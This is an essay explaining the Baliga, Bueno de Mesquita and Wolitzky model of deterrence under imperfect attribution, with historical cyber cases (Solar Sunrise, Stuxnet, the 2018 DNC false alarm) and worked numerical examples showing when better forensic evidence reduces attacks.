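# When better forensic attribution strengthens or weakens deterrence

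## Deterring an act when the culprit is uncertain

Deterrence by punishment means trying to prevent a harmful act by threatening whoever commits it with a penalty that outweighs the gain. States use it against invasion and sabotage, and criminal courts use it against theft. It depends on attribution, which means judging, with some probability, who carried out an act. There is rarely much doubt about who launched a missile, but there often is about who broke into a computer, and there might be about who carried out a banned AI training run.

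American officials faced this difficulty as early as February 1998. On 3 February, the Air Force's computer emergency team told the FBI that someone was breaking into military networks through a known software flaw, and a joint investigation began under the name Solar Sunrise. In *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment, October 1999*, his Senate testimony as head of the FBI's infrastructure protection centre, Michael Vatis (1999) said the intruders got into at least 200 unclassified military systems, including machines at seven Air Force bases. The United States was then building up forces in the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Investigators found that some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that the National Security Archive (2023) describes as one of the only internet gateways into Iraq. The timing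 and the route led many people to believe that Iraq was responsible.

The culprits were three teenagers. On 25 February agents searched the homes of two boys in California, who confessed and gave information about a third suspect in Israel, according to a memo by the FBI's director, Freeh (1998), *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC*. The third was Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been guiding the other two. An Israeli court eventually sentenced him to six months of community service and fined him about $18,000, according to The Register's *Solar Sunrise hacker 'Analyzer' escapes jail*.

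It is harder to say how close the mistake came to causing harm. James Adams (1998), who ran a security company, recounted that Americans went to a building in Abu Dhabi to deal with the supposed Iraqi operation and found a router, a device that passes internet traffic along. Later writers have called the visitors a strike team. But John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, gave a calmer account within weeks of the arrests. He said in Kozaryn (1998), *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, that after about the first week officials thought the culprits were "probably hackers", though the overseas link kept them from being sure. By his account, officials seriously suspected Iraq for a while but never concluded that it was responsible. In attribution, the defender usually estimates the probability that a suspect is responsible, revises it as evidence comes in, and may have to act while that estimate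 is still changing.

### The expected penalty

Here, an "attack" is any act that the threat of punishment is meant to prevent, such as a cyberattack, a burglary or the release of a forbidden AI model. An "attacker" is any actor who could commit it, including one who never does. The "defender" is the victim or enforcer who sees the evidence and decides whether to punish.

The usual account of how uncertainty weakens deterrence is a single multiplication:

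expected penalty = penalty × probability of correct attribution

Suppose an attack is worth 40 to the attacker and the penalty is 100. If the chance of correct attribution is 30%, the expected penalty is 30, which is less than the attack is worth, so the attacker still expects to gain. Raising that chance to 50% raises the expected penalty to 50, and the attacker expects to lose.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, trace this reasoning through many earlier works on cyber conflict. That reasoning explains much of the appeal of forensic work. A defender stuck at 30% could deter the same attacker by raising the penalty above 133, but a state may be unwilling to use a penalty that large, and a court may lack the power to impose one. Better evidence seems to offer the same deterrence without a harsher threat.

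The multiplication assumes that punishment is automatic, but someone has to judge the evidence and decide whether to punish. The chance of being identified therefore deters an attacker only to the extent that it raises the chance of being punished. Defenders have reason to hesitate, because punishing the wrong party is unjust, can start a new conflict, and leaves the real culprit unpunished. If the defender in the example reaches 50% confidence and judges that too low to act on, the attacker expects no penalty, whatever the formula gives.

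Attackers also respond to the chance of failure. The US Department of Defense's 2015 *Cyber Strategy* includes both threatening attackers with unacceptable consequences and making attacks less likely to succeed. Strategists call the second approach deterrence by denial. Locks, patches and backups work this way, even when the defender cannot identify the attacker.

### Signals and three ways to misread them

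The defender must infer guilt from a signal, which is everything it can observe that bears on whether an attack occurred and who did it. Baliga and colleagues write that the signal for a computer intrusion may include which systems the intruder chose, where the servers were, and the language and style of the malicious code. In Solar Sunrise, it also included the timing of military events.

One possible signal is the null signal, which looks like business as usual and after which the defender punishes nobody. A defender can see the damage and still receive the null signal, because machines break and files go missing every day for innocent reasons.

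Something close to this happened at Natanz, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where a computer worm called Stuxnet made centrifuges malfunction over more than a year. Baliga and colleagues use the case as their example of a detection failure, an attack that leaves only the null signal. They say that while the worm was at work, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, engineering incompetence or domestic sabotage. (To the extent that anyone at Natanz seriously suspected a saboteur on the staff, the case is also one of blaming the wrong party.) A Belarusian security firm found the worm on computers in Iran in June 2010, according to Wired's *Iran: Computer Malware Sabotaged Uranium Centrifuges* (2010), and by that November it had infected more than 100,000 systems worldwide. President Ahmadinejad admitted that malware had caused problems with the centrifuges and blamed Israel and "the West". The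 detection failure was temporary, but while Iran blamed bad equipment, it did not know there was an attack to respond to.

In the reverse case, a false alarm, there is evidence of an attack that never happened. In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, told the FBI about what appeared to be an attempt by Russian hackers to get into its voter database. The evidence was a fake website of the kind used to steal passwords. A technology company working for the party's Michigan branch had built it to test security, without telling the national committee. "This was an unauthorized test, not an attack," the committee's security chief, Bob Lord, said in Barrow (2018), *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*. Lord also said, in a statement carried by SecurityWeek, that the test had copied several features of real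 attacks on the voter file. Those features made it a good test but also made it look like the work of a foreign government.

Finally, misidentification occurs when evidence from one actor's attack points to another. Solar Sunrise is an example, since the break-ins were real and only the suspect was wrong. The Register's description of it as America's first "infowar false alarm" is therefore loose by these definitions, though fair as journalism. Nothing in the FBI's account suggests that the teenagers wanted Iraq to take the blame, but other attackers mislead investigators deliberately. When hackers stole material from the Democratic National Committee during the 2016 election campaign, a supposedly lone Romanian calling himself Guccifer 2.0 initially got the credit. US authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had carried out the theft and invented him as cover.

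A guilty attacker escapes after a detection failure and usually escapes after a misidentification, so the multiplication treats the two as the same loss. But after a detection failure the defender does nothing, because it doesn't know it has been attacked. After a misidentification it knows it has been attacked, probably wants to respond, and suspects an innocent party. A false alarm also leads it to suspect an innocent party, but there is no guilty one to find. A forensic improvement can reduce one of these errors without changing the others, or even make another more common. For example, a more sensitive alarm misses fewer intrusions but often produces more false alarms.

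### What there is to attribute

Asking who carried out an attack involves several questions: whether an attack happened at all, which machine or AI model was used, which person or organisation was behind it, and who decided that it should happen. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, draws much the same distinctions for computer intrusions. He separates attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator who set the intrusion in motion, and to the adversary who bears ultimate responsibility, with a prior question of whether there was any malice.

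Even that prior question can be hard to answer. Lin imagines an employee, Bill, who finds that a spreadsheet has vanished from his computer. Network records show that his supervisor's machine deleted it the evening before. She denies deleting it. She may have forgotten, she may be lying, someone may have tricked her into deleting the file, or someone may have used her account. The records correctly identify the machine, but they are consistent with an accident, a crime by the supervisor, or a crime against her.

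Lin's longer example begins with an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who is eighty-four. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken over her machine from a computer in Greece. The group's head is a close friend of a Russian security service officer, who had mentioned over dinner two weeks earlier that he was having some trouble with a facility in San Francisco. Investigators can find Karen's computer fairly easily, but tracing the attack from there to Greece may take a warrant or a foreign government's help. Showing that George was at the keyboard, and not somebody else with his password, takes other kinds of evidence, such as an informant or a question he once posted in a forum. Even if the investigators knew every fact about the keystrokes, they could still disagree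 about whether to blame Greece, China, the gang or Russia. Lin treats that judgement as largely legal and political, because no settled rule assigns responsibility for such a chain.

In the early 2000s, intruders stole Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks, in a series of thefts later known as Titan Rain. The thefts were not in doubt, and experts suspected the Chinese government, but rogue Chinese civilians or another country laying a false trail could have been responsible. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), the United States did not retaliate because of this uncertainty. States sometimes encourage such ambiguity. The Defense Department warned in its strategy that non-state groups can provide cover for government operators, and Lohn (2025), in *The Impact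 of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that some criminal gangs include state hackers moonlighting for money.

Investigators also do not always answer the questions in order. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a group it called APT1, which had been spying on a wide range of organisations since 2006. By Lin's account, Mandiant traced much of the traffic to internet addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the remote-control sessions it examined used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It built profiles of several hackers without being certain of their real names, but it had high confidence that the organisation behind them was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, whose mission, resources and location matched the group's.

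Every forensic method that works by matching has a further limit. A DNA profile or a distinctive typing rhythm may belong to only one person, but investigators can use it to name that person only if a database already links the pattern to a name. Without the database, Lin points out, they can establish at most that the same unknown person committed two intrusions.

How far a defender must trace an attack, from machine to person to government, depends on how it intends to respond. Blocking an attack in progress may require identifying only the machine. A prosecutor must identify a person, as the US Justice Department did when it indicted five members of the Chinese army for stealing commercial secrets. Sanctions against a government require evidence of who ordered the attack, or at least who tolerated it. The error in Solar Sunrise was quite narrow, because investigators were right that the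 traffic had passed through Emirnet and wrong only in linking a machine in the Gulf to the government in Baghdad. The troop movements made that link seem stronger than it was.

### The official view

American policy has long assumed that better attribution means better deterrence. In 2015, the Department of Defense wrote that "attribution is a fundamental part of an effective cyber deterrence strategy," arguing that anonymity enables attacks. It said it had invested significantly in collecting and analysing intelligence to reduce that anonymity, and that public or private attribution could help dissuade attackers from trying. In 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta had already warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them and hold them accountable.

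Not everyone agreed on how far the older theory applied. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, told Congress in 2011 that casually carrying over ideas of deterrence from physical conflict, where attribution is assumed, was "a recipe for failure". His complaint about poor attribution can easily be taken to mean that more attribution is the cure. Rid and Buchanan complicated that conclusion in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* by arguing that "attribution is what states make of it", a judgement that governments reach and not simply a technical problem.

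The multiplication supports the official view, and in the simplest case that view must be right. A defender who always identified and punished the culprit would deter anyone whose gain was smaller than the penalty. Real investments achieve less. They detect some attacks that would have gone unnoticed, or clear some innocent suspects, or turn a vague suspicion into a firm one while leaving other cases as unclear as before. The 2015 strategy called for intelligence, forensics and warning together, without separating the errors that each might reduce. Governments now face similar choices about AI, where the options include records of computing power, tests that trace a model to its developer, watermarks and usage logs. For each option, the multiplication does not settle whether better evidence makes the defender more or less willing to punish.

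## How suspicion of one actor protects the others

A defender is more likely to punish a suspect that looks guilty, and how guilty it looks depends partly on how everyone else behaves. If one country hacks constantly, a defender who finds an intrusion will tend to blame that country, and the others can hack at less risk. Baliga and colleagues modeled this idea as a game, which in economics means a mathematical description of what each party can do, what it knows and what it stands to gain.

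### The game

One defender faces any number of attackers. Chance may give one attacker an opening, such as a newly found weakness in the defender's network, and that attacker decides whether to use it. Sometimes nobody gets an opening. The defender then receives a signal and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

Each attacker knows how much an attack would be worth to it, and the defender knows exactly how much it would gain from punishing the right party. The other players know only the range of likely values for each of these. The defender sees the signal and knows how likely that signal is after an attack by each attacker and after no attack, but it cannot see whether anyone had an opportunity to attack or took it.

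Baliga and colleagues measure a potential attacker's benefit from attacking relative to its loss from being punished, which they set at 1. An attack worth 40 to an actor facing a penalty of 100 therefore has a benefit of 0.4. The actor gets this benefit if it attacks and loses 1 if the defender punishes it, whether or not it is guilty. The defender loses a fixed amount from any attack. If it punishes a guilty party, it gains *y*, which is between 0 and 1, perhaps because punishment interrupts the attack or builds a reputation for toughness. If it punishes an innocent party, it gets *y* − 1, which is always a loss. Punishing the guilty party never fully makes up for the attack, so the defender always prefers not to be attacked.

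The evidence must also meet two conditions. Every signal other than the null signal must be at least as likely when a given attacker strikes as when nobody does, and the null signal must never make anyone look guilty enough to punish.

### From evidence to suspicion

Suppose there are two attackers, A and B. On each occasion, three outcomes are equally likely: A gets an opening, B gets one, or neither does. Each attacker uses half of its openings. Over 600 occasions, A and B each attack about 100 times, and there is no attack on the other 400.

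When B attacks, the evidence points to B 60% of the time and to A 20% of the time, and the defender notices nothing the remaining 20% of the time. The same rates apply when A attacks, with A and B swapped. When nobody attacks, a false alarm points to A 5% of the time and to B another 5%.

Over the 600 occasions, evidence pointing to B comes from 60 of B's attacks, 20 of A's attacks and 20 false alarms. B is guilty in 60 of these 100 cases, so when the evidence points to B, the defender's suspicion of B should be 60%. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. The rule weighs each explanation by how common it is as well as by how well it fits the evidence.

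This 60% equals the chance that B's attacks point to B, but that is a coincidence. If both attackers used only a quarter of their openings, the evidence would be just as reliable, but suspicion of B would be 46%, because a larger share of the cases would be false alarms.

The general formula in the model is:

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(s) ÷ [ n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)) ]

Here βᵢ(s) is suspicion of attacker i after signal s, n is the number of attackers, γ is the chance that somebody gets an opening, and pᵢ is the share of its openings that attacker i uses. The chance of the signal is πᵢ(s) if i attacks and π₀(s) if nobody does. The numerator is how often i's attacks produce the signal, and the denominator is how often the signal occurs for any reason, including false alarms. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.2 ÷ 0.333, or 60% again.

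### When the defender punishes and when an attack pays

Punishing attacker i brings the defender *y* for certain and costs it 1 if i is innocent. It therefore punishes when the benefit of correct retaliation exceeds the probability of innocence:

yᵢ > 1 − βᵢ(s)

When suspicion is at 60%, the defender punishes B if *y* is above 0.4. A defender whose *y* is 0.3 has a retaliation threshold of 70%.

Attackers do not know *y*, but suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8. It then exceeds 0.4 half the time, and the defender punishes B after half of the signals that point to B. After evidence pointing to A, suspicion of B is only 20%, too low for even the most eager defender to punish B.

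An attacker compares what it would gain with how much the attack would *add* to its risk of punishment. The smallest benefit at which attacking pays is its cutoff:

xᵢ* = Σₛ [ πᵢ(s) − π₀(s) ] × rᵢ(s)

The sum runs over all the signals, and rᵢ(s) is the chance that the defender punishes i after signal s. The subtraction accounts for false alarms, which can lead the defender to punish an actor that didn't attack. The chance of evidence pointing to B is 60% if B attacks and 5% if nobody attacks, and the defender punishes B half the time when such evidence appears. B's cutoff is therefore (0.60 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.275.

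With a penalty of 100, any attack worth more than 27.5 to B is worth making. Multiplying the penalty by the 60% chance of correct attribution gives a higher threshold of 60. Most of the gap comes from the defender's reluctance to act on evidence that is right only 60% of the time.

If the value of B's openings is spread evenly between 0 and 0.55, half of them are worth more than 0.275, and B uses that half. This matches the rate the defender assumed when it calculated its suspicion, and A's rate also matches what the defender assumed. This is an equilibrium, because nobody has a reason to change course.

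The private information in the model serves a technical purpose besides realism. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, describe the older version with a single attacker, in which both sides know all the payoffs. In that version, a heavier penalty does not reduce attacks, because the defender punishes less often, until attacking is exactly as tempting as before. They regard this result as extreme, and it disappears once the benefits vary and each side's benefits are private.

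### One aggressor gives the rest cover

Now suppose that attacking becomes much more valuable to A, by 0.5 on every opening, so that A uses all of them. Over 600 occasions it attacks 200 times. If B has not yet changed its behaviour, evidence pointing to B now comes from 60 of B's attacks, 40 of A's and 15 false alarms. Suspicion of B falls from 60% to 52% because A has become a more plausible alternative, even though B's attacks leave the same traces as before.

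The defender now acts on such evidence only 40% of the time. B's cutoff falls to 0.22, and B at first uses about 60% of its openings. This makes B look guiltier again, which undoes part of the effect, and B settles at using 56% of them. The table shows B's final share for three levels of aggression by A.

| Share of its openings A uses | Suspicion of B when evidence points to B | Chance the defender then punishes B | B's cutoff | Share of its openings B uses |
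|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 55% | 0.34 | 39% |
| Half | 60% | 50% | 0.275 | 50% |
| All | 55% | 44% | 0.24 | 56% |

This is strategic complementarity, which means that when one actor attacks more, the others gain from attacking more too. A's attacks help B only by affecting the defender's reasoning about who is to blame, so the two need not cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the defender as having a finite supply of suspicion, some of which the aggressor uses up. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, however many attackers there are.

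The effect also works in reverse. In the first row of the table, attacking has become worthless to A, and B's attack rate drops to 39%. This is partly because evidence resembling A's work no longer diverts suspicion from B. After such evidence, suspicion of B is 37%, which is high enough for some defenders to punish B.

The number of times B is punished is a misleading measure of how well B is deterred. When A goes from using half of its openings to using all of them, that number rises from 50 to about 54 in 600 occasions. The whole increase comes from mistaken punishments, mostly for attacks that A carried out. B cannot prevent these by behaving well, so they do not deter it. B is deterred by the chance that one of its own attacks is followed by evidence pointing to B and then punishment, and that chance falls from 30% to 26%.

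If attribution were perfect, A's aggression would give B no cover, and the defender could deal with each attacker separately. The cover also depends on what the defender believes. If A became more aggressive and the defender failed to notice, the defender would suspect B as much as before. In equilibrium the defender is right about how often each attacker attacks, but a real intelligence agency would find this hard to estimate.

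Baliga and colleagues see the mechanism in false-flag operations such as the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in that attack. North Korea was already a natural suspect after its hack of Sony Pictures. The case is good evidence that attackers like to pose as an actor already notorious for attacks. Baliga and colleagues also suggest that Russia attacked *more often* because North Korea was so active, but the evidence for this is weaker, since nobody knows what Russia would have done otherwise.

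### Why the attacks do not snowball

If A's attacks encourage B to attack, and B's encourage A, it seems that both could keep attacking indefinitely. Economists have found this result in models of crime waves. *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok 1997) starts from the fact that more crime strains the police and congests the courts, so each offender is less likely to be punished.

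*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) models two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one of them. The authority investigates whoever looks more suspicious and always discovers the truth. Suppose the penalty is 100 and a lone offender has a 90% chance of being investigated, so the expected penalty for offending alone is 90. If both offend, each has a 50% chance of escaping, and the expected penalty falls to 50. If the crime is worth 70 to each of them, both staying honest is an equilibrium and so is both offending, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

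The model of imperfect attribution has only one equilibrium because suspicion, unlike police time, does not run out. It depends on how often each actor attacks relative to the others. Suppose A and B both go from attacking at a quarter of their opportunities to half, and then to all. Evidence pointing to B is still three times as likely to come from B as from A, but false alarms become a smaller share of all alarms. Suspicion of B therefore rises from 46% to 60% and then to 71%, and both attackers face more punishment per attack.

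The same observation proves that there is only one equilibrium. Suppose there were several. Complementarity guarantees that in one of them, the violent equilibrium, everybody attacks at least as often as in any other. Between a quieter equilibrium and this one, some attacker's rate rises by at least as large a proportion as anyone else's. That attacker must look at least as guilty after every sign of an attack in the violent equilibrium as in the quieter one, so it faces at least as much punishment and has no reason to attack more. Its rate therefore cannot have risen, and since no other rate rose by a larger proportion, nobody else's has either. The two equilibria are the same.

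When a town can settle into either a high-crime or an honest equilibrium, a temporary surge of police could move it from the first to the second, and the honesty might last after the extra officers left. With only one equilibrium, attack rates would drift back once the defender relaxed, but one bad year would not leave the defender permanently worse off.

Real defenders probably face some of both problems. The uniqueness proof assumes that the quality of the evidence doesn't depend on the number of attacks. If there were too many intrusions for analysts to investigate properly, the evidence about each would get worse, and the crime-wave logic could apply again.

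### Why a minor actor still matters

A uses all of its openings and B uses 56%. If a busy defender therefore treated every attack as A's work, B would face no punishment, its cutoff would fall to zero, and it would use every opening. A would benefit too, because it would be guilty in only 71% of the cases that pointed to it, down from 77%. A defender who realised this would have to punish A less readily.

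So the defender must still suspect B to some extent. Baliga and colleagues show that when the evidence is equally good about every attacker, the naturally more aggressive ones have higher cutoffs. In the example, A attacks only if an attack is worth at least 0.41 to it, while B's cutoff is 0.24. A would therefore pass up some opportunities that B would take, which narrows the difference between their attack rates.

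Wolitzky and his co-authors use this result to criticise the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy, which focused on Russia and China. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky said that habitually retaliating against those two countries "gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks". Attacks by North Korea and Iran would then make Russia and China less suspect. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, which he and his co-authors wrote for The National Interest, accordingly calls deterrence in cyberspace "global and interconnected". The warning is strongest where the evidence is poor, because a defender who can reliably recognise North Korean code gives North Korea little cover by watching Russia closely.

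The same reasoning applies outside computing. In Wolitzky's other example, several firms are polluting a river, and singling out one firm for punishment can embolden the rest.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single defender who never attacks anyone and punished parties who never hit back, and both assumptions could matter a good deal. Baliga and colleagues sketch what might happen if every player could be both attacker and victim. Suppose B attacks A, and A mistakenly retaliates against C. C may then strike A if it can tell who hit it, which would spread the conflict. Poor attribution could prevent this, because C may do nothing if it cannot identify its attacker. Better evidence could therefore deter some first strikes while making the remaining ones more likely to escalate. Baliga and colleagues only suggest this possibility and do not solve the larger game.

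When an attacker has several potential victims, identifying it may not be enough to get it punished, because bystanders also need to know what it wants. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, study bystanders who see someone else attacked and have to work out whether the attacker has a local grievance or has begun a campaign against them all. If the attack looks local, they stay out of it, and the isolated victim surrenders.

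The assumption of at most one attack at a time is easier to defend. If openings arrive independently and at random moments, two attackers will practically never get one at the same instant. Even simultaneous attacks do not undermine the results if each leaves separate evidence and the costs are additive. The assumption becomes a problem when attackers coordinate. *The Punisher's Dilemma* (de Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) models citizens deciding whether to join a protest, where the government finds it costly to repress a large one. Harsher punishment can then *increase* participation if it also costs the government more to impose, because the government becomes less willing to use it on a large crowd and people have more reason to join one. Independent attackers in the attribution model do not have this safety in numbers.

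Baliga and colleagues also assume that a defender who knew the culprit for certain would always want to punish. A government that feared escalation might not, and better evidence would not make it willing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe one way a long relationship can make threats credible. The defender contests any move that appears to cross a fixed line, because letting one pass would signal that it will let others pass. This works only if both sides see the same evidence and care enough about the future. The adversary must also rarely cross the line by accident, but become much more likely to cross it if it pushes a little harder. Their model has only one adversary, so it does not show how a defender should draw such lines for several suspects at once.

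If the defender can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, for example through a military doctrine, one attacker's aggression no longer always encourages the others. When A attacks more, the defender tends to shift punishment from B to A. But this makes each attack by B more harmful to the defender, which is now more likely to punish A for it by mistake. The defender therefore has a stronger reason to deter B, and may commit to punishing B more than it otherwise would. This can partly or wholly offset the protection that B gains from suspicion of A.

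*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) examines a game in which the defender sends messages about its ability to retaliate that the attacker cannot check. In some equilibria these messages deter attacks. An earlier version by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) also contains an equilibrium in which the defender does better by encouraging attacks, a result they call "anti-deterrence". When attacks are more frequent, retaliation is less often a mistake, and the defender can draw attacks towards times when it is well prepared. Baliga and colleagues rule out such a result by assuming that the defender always prefers not to be attacked.

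Finally, the defender in the model has a complete list of suspects. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, points out that games of attribution generally share this assumption, and studies the decision to strike a known party when unseen ones may respond. In one of Dam's examples, striking a known aggressor is reliably the better choice only while the chance that some unseen party will act stays below about 45%. Dam's model is about survival and contains no forensic evidence, but an incomplete list of suspects is also a problem for attribution. An attacker missing from the defender's list starts with a suspicion of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. It runs no risk of punishment, and the defender blames the suspects it already has for whatever that attacker does.

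## Better evidence that strengthens deterrence

Better forensic evidence changes how guilty each suspect looks, which changes whom the defender punishes and how often each attacker attacks. The new attack rates then change how guilty each suspect looks, and the cycle repeats. Baliga and colleagues prove that a test can give the direction of the final effect on attacks without tracing the whole cycle, and they use it to identify four kinds of improvement that never encourage attacks.

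### A test at the old attack rates

The test first holds attack rates at their levels from before the improvement, as if attackers had not yet reacted. With these rates and the new evidence, one calculates how suspicious the defender would be after each signal, how often the defender would punish, and how much an attack would therefore add to each actor's risk of punishment. The cutoff formula gives this added risk.

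If every actor's added risk is at least as high as before, nobody attacks more once everyone has adjusted. An actor whose added risk has gone up attacks less, unless it had already stopped attacking or still finds every opening worth using. This is Theorem 2 in the paper.

The proof reuses the argument that there is only one equilibrium. If some actors attacked more after the improvement, the one whose attack rate grew by the largest proportion would look at least as guilty as assumed in the test, so it would face at least the added risk calculated there. That risk is no lower than before the improvement, so the actor would have no reason to attack more.

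The test is inconclusive when an improvement raises the added risk for one actor and lowers it for another. It also gives the direction of the change but not its size.

### Moving attacks from one signal to another

Many improvements change the evidence that one actor's attacks leave. Theorem 3 covers the case where some attacks by an actor, B, stop producing one signal and start producing another. No actor attacks more often if the defender never punished B after the old signal and never punished anyone except B after the new one.

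B neither loses nor gains protection when its attacks stop producing the old signal, because that signal never led to its punishment. The other actors look guiltier after the old signal, since B's attacks now explain fewer such cases. After the new signal, B looks guiltier and the others look less guilty, but the defender already wasn't punishing the others after that signal. No actor's added risk falls, so Theorem 2 applies.

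In the running example, A and B each attack 100 times in 600 occasions. For each attacker, the evidence points to the right one after 60 attacks and to the other after 20, while the remaining 20 attacks go unnoticed. There are also 20 false alarms against each. The defender never punishes B when the evidence points to A, as the theorem requires.

Suppose investigators now correct half of their mistakes about B's attacks, so that the evidence in 10 of those attacks points to B instead of A. At the old attack rates, evidence pointing to B is right in 70 of 110 cases, or 64%, and evidence pointing to A is right in 60 of 90, or 67%. Both cutoffs rise from 0.275, B's to 0.35 and A's to 0.32.

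At a cutoff of 0.35, B would use only 36% of its openings. But when attacks are rarer, false alarms make up more of the evidence, so the defender hesitates more. B ends up using 41% of its openings, and A uses 45%.

The null signal fits either half of the theorem because the defender punishes nobody after seeing it. An improvement can therefore make attacks that used to produce the null signal point clearly to the culprit, or make attacks that used to point to someone else produce the null signal.

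### Detecting attacks that investigators can identify

The simplest improvement that strengthens deterrence is detecting attacks that used to go unnoticed and attributing them correctly. Baliga and colleagues consider what would have happened if Stuxnet had contained a technical feature unique to American cyberattacks. Iran could have invested in finding that feature without any added risk of blaming another country. The United States would have had more to fear from attacking, and Iran's other adversaries would have been less able to attack without being suspected.

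In the running example, suppose half of B's unnoticed attacks now leave evidence pointing to B. The evidence then points to B in 70% of its attacks, and once both attackers have adjusted, B uses 42% of its openings. A's rate also falls slightly, to 49%, even though the evidence from its own attacks is no better than before. Because B attacks less, evidence pointing to A is less likely to come from an attack by B, so the defender is slightly more willing to act on it.

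The condition is strict because nobody other than B can face punishment after the new signal, but it holds automatically if that signal can come only from B's attacks or from a false alarm.

### Missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong party

More surprisingly, a defender can sometimes deter attacks better when it detects fewer of them. Suppose 10 of the 20 attacks by B that left evidence pointing to A now leave none. B is no safer than before, because the defender never punished B after such evidence. But evidence pointing to A is now right 67% of the time instead of 60%, and the defender acts on it more often. A's use of its openings falls to 45%, and B's falls to 49% because A provides less cover. Total attacks fall from 200 to about 189.

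Baliga and colleagues apply this to Solar Sunrise. They argue that if the risk of confusing independent hackers with Iraq made the United States unwilling to respond to real Iraqi attacks, it would have been better off unable to detect the hackers. The example fits the theorem poorly, because the theorem requires that the hackers would have escaped punishment anyway, and the evidence eventually pointed to them.

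Detection also has uses that the model leaves out. A network owner who learns of a break-in can close the hole and check what the intruder took, even without learning who the intruder was. The result shows that misidentification harms *deterrence* more than a missed attack does when the culprit escapes either way, but that is a poor reason to turn off detection.

### Fewer false alarms

Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence in two ways. First, an actor that stays peaceful is less likely to be punished for an attack that never happened, so attacking raises its risk of punishment by more. Second, any remaining sign of an attack is more likely to be genuine, so the defender is more willing to punish.

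Halving the false alarms in the example shows both effects. Evidence still points to B 60% of the time if B attacks, but only 2.5% of the time if nobody does. If the defender still punished B half the time after such evidence, B's cutoff would rise from 0.275 to 0.2875. But the defender's suspicion of B also rises, from 60% to 67%, which raises the cutoff to about 0.34 at the old attack rates. After both attackers adjust, each uses 41% of its openings. Most of the gain in deterrence comes from the defender's greater confidence.

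Some false alarms are easy to prevent. In 2018, an unannounced security test caused one at the Democratic National Committee. Baliga and colleagues suggest procedures that make a test harder to mistake for an attack, which would make the United States more willing to respond to real attacks. Advance notice of each test would prevent much of this confusion without new forensic techniques.

### Detecting more attacks of every kind

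New sensors often catch more attacks without making any of them easier to trace. Baliga and colleagues show that this still helps if detection is independent of identification, meaning that the newly detected attacks point to the right culprit as often as the old ones did. Suspicion is then:

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ δ ρᵢ(s) ÷ [ γ δ Σⱼ pⱼ ρⱼ(s) + (n − γ Σⱼ pⱼ) φ ρ₀(s) ]

δ is the chance of detecting an attack, and φ is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. ρᵢ(s) is the chance that the evidence takes the form s when the defender detects an attack by i, and ρ₀(s) is the chance that it takes that form in a false alarm. Dividing the top and bottom by φ leaves δ and φ only in the ratio δ/φ. If attack rates and the quality of identification are fixed, suspicion therefore depends on how many times more likely an alarm is after an attack than without one.

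The running example has this form. The defender detects 80% of attacks, the evidence points to the right culprit in three quarters of those, and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so the ratio is 8. If detection rises to 90%, the ratio rises to 9, and the defender's suspicion of B after evidence pointing to B rises from 60% to 61%. If attack rates stayed the same, B's cutoff would rise to 0.32, mainly because more of its attacks would leave evidence. Both attackers end up using 44% of their openings.

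Baliga and colleagues call better detection "strategically equivalent" to fewer false alarms in this case, which is true for suspicion but overstates their similarity for deterrence. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 8.9% would also raise the ratio to 9, but B's cutoff would reach only 0.29. A system that detected 40% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5% would keep suspicion at the original 60% but halve B's cutoff, because half as many attacks would leave any evidence.

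The ratio also helps in judging a more sensitive alarm. If detection rose to 90% but the false-alarm rate doubled to 20%, the ratio would fall to 4.5 and suspicion of B to 52%. The defender would detect more attacks but deter fewer, because B's cutoff would fall to 0.23.

The table shows the results after both attackers have adjusted. It can't be used to rank the improvements, because the assumed changes differ in size and the table leaves out their cost.

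| Change in the evidence | Share of its openings A uses | Share of its openings B uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Half of B's attacks that pointed to A now point to B | 45% | 41% |
| Half of B's unnoticed attacks now point to B | 49% | 42% |
| Half of B's attacks that pointed to A now go unnoticed | 45% | 49% |
| Half as many false alarms | 41% | 41% |
| Detection of all attacks rises from 80% to 90% | 44% | 44% |

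### Does punishing the innocent weaken deterrence?

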